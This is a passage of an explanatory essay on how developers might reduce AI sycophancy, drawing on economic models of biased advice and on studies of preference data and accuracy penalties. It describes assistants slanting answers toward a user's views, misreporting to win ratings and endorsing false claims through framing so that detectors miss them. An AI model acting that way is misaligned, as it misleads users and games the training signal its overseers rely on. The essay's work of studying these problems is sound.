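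Rating a chatbot on simulated outcomes works because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. But whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact, while a simulation of a tax's effects might reproduce the public's misconceptions and so confirm them. Hindsight also wouldn't remove the problem in Morris's model, where an adviser can be right and still look biased.

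Developers may not need to verify every answer. In the worked case, the newspaper stopped slanting when readers had about a 47% chance of learning the truth. An assistant that is certain of the answer has more to lose by misreporting it, so the same calculation gives a lower threshold of about 19%. Checking a random fifth of answers could be enough, provided that the model can't predict which ones the developers will check.

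### Independent checkers and separate raters

A second opinion helps only if it is based on separate evidence. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, ten outlets with one owner slant as much as a single outlet, because they confirm one another's reports. A grader from the assistant's developer might share the assistant's errors, or reward the qualities that the developer wants to advertise. An outside grader with no better evidence could make the same mistakes. Graders that check facts independently need expertise and time, which makes them expensive.

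Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their analysis of preference data with two other graders and still found an overall preference for agreement, which was again weakest in Community Alignment. This makes it less likely that the result came from one grader's errors, but all three could make the same errors.

Developers could also stop users from rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that this would reduce sycophancy, because a rater who shares the user's mistake prefers to see it confirmed. The change would do little about mistakes that most people share, or about raters who favour a kind answer even when they know that the user is wrong. An outside rater also knows less about what the user needed.

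### Evidence, and what the assistant knows about the user

Links to sources let users check what an assistant claims, so its answer is no longer pure cheap talk. But an answer can be slanted even if every statement in it is true, as when the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment offered more arguments on the participant's side. A user can check the arguments she sees but may not know what the assistant left out. Checking also takes time, and users often turn to an assistant to save time.

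In Orzach's model of advisers with hard evidence, committing in advance to disclosure helps when reputation matters enough. A developer could do something similar by having the assistant collect evidence before it sees the user's opinion. This follows the standard in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where an unbiased chatbot ignores the user's hypothesis when it produces evidence. The assistant could still slant its summary once it sees the opinion, so a separate model that hasn't seen the opinion might have to write the summary.

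Withholding the user's profile would remove only one source of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models also agreed more after a conversation that revealed personal details, even when the details belonged to a different fictional user. Long analytical text with no personal details slightly reduced agreement. Users would also lose the benefits of a profile, such as recipe recommendations that take an allergy into account. Developers could keep such practical facts and withhold political and moral opinions, which an assistant doesn't need to recommend a recipe.

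### Rewarding accuracy directly

Developers can also change the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false claim, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example, it would be log(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, which cancels the advantage that raters give to endorsing answers. The model would then endorse the false claim 30% of the time, as it did before training. A larger penalty could lower that rate but would move the model further from what raters prefer.

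The researchers didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several answers. To use the penalty, developers need to know which claims are false and detect when an answer endorses them. Penalising agreement with every claim would discourage the assistant from confirming users' correct claims. Training could also favour answers that the detector misses, such as those that endorse a false claim through their framing rather than explicitly.

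When the correct answer is known, developers can reward the assistant for giving it, regardless of what raters think. When the answer is uncertain, they can use a scoring rule that gives the assistant the best expected score for reporting its true probability estimate. But Arghal and colleagues note that some of the guarantees of these rules fail when the forecast influences a decision that affects the outcome, as when a forecast of failure leads the user to do the task herself.

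Rewarding accuracy also requires someone to decide which answers are correct. This is easy for arithmetic but contentious for the effects of immigration, and many political questions depend on values as well as facts. If the people who decide share a misconception, the assistant will learn to repeat it to everyone.
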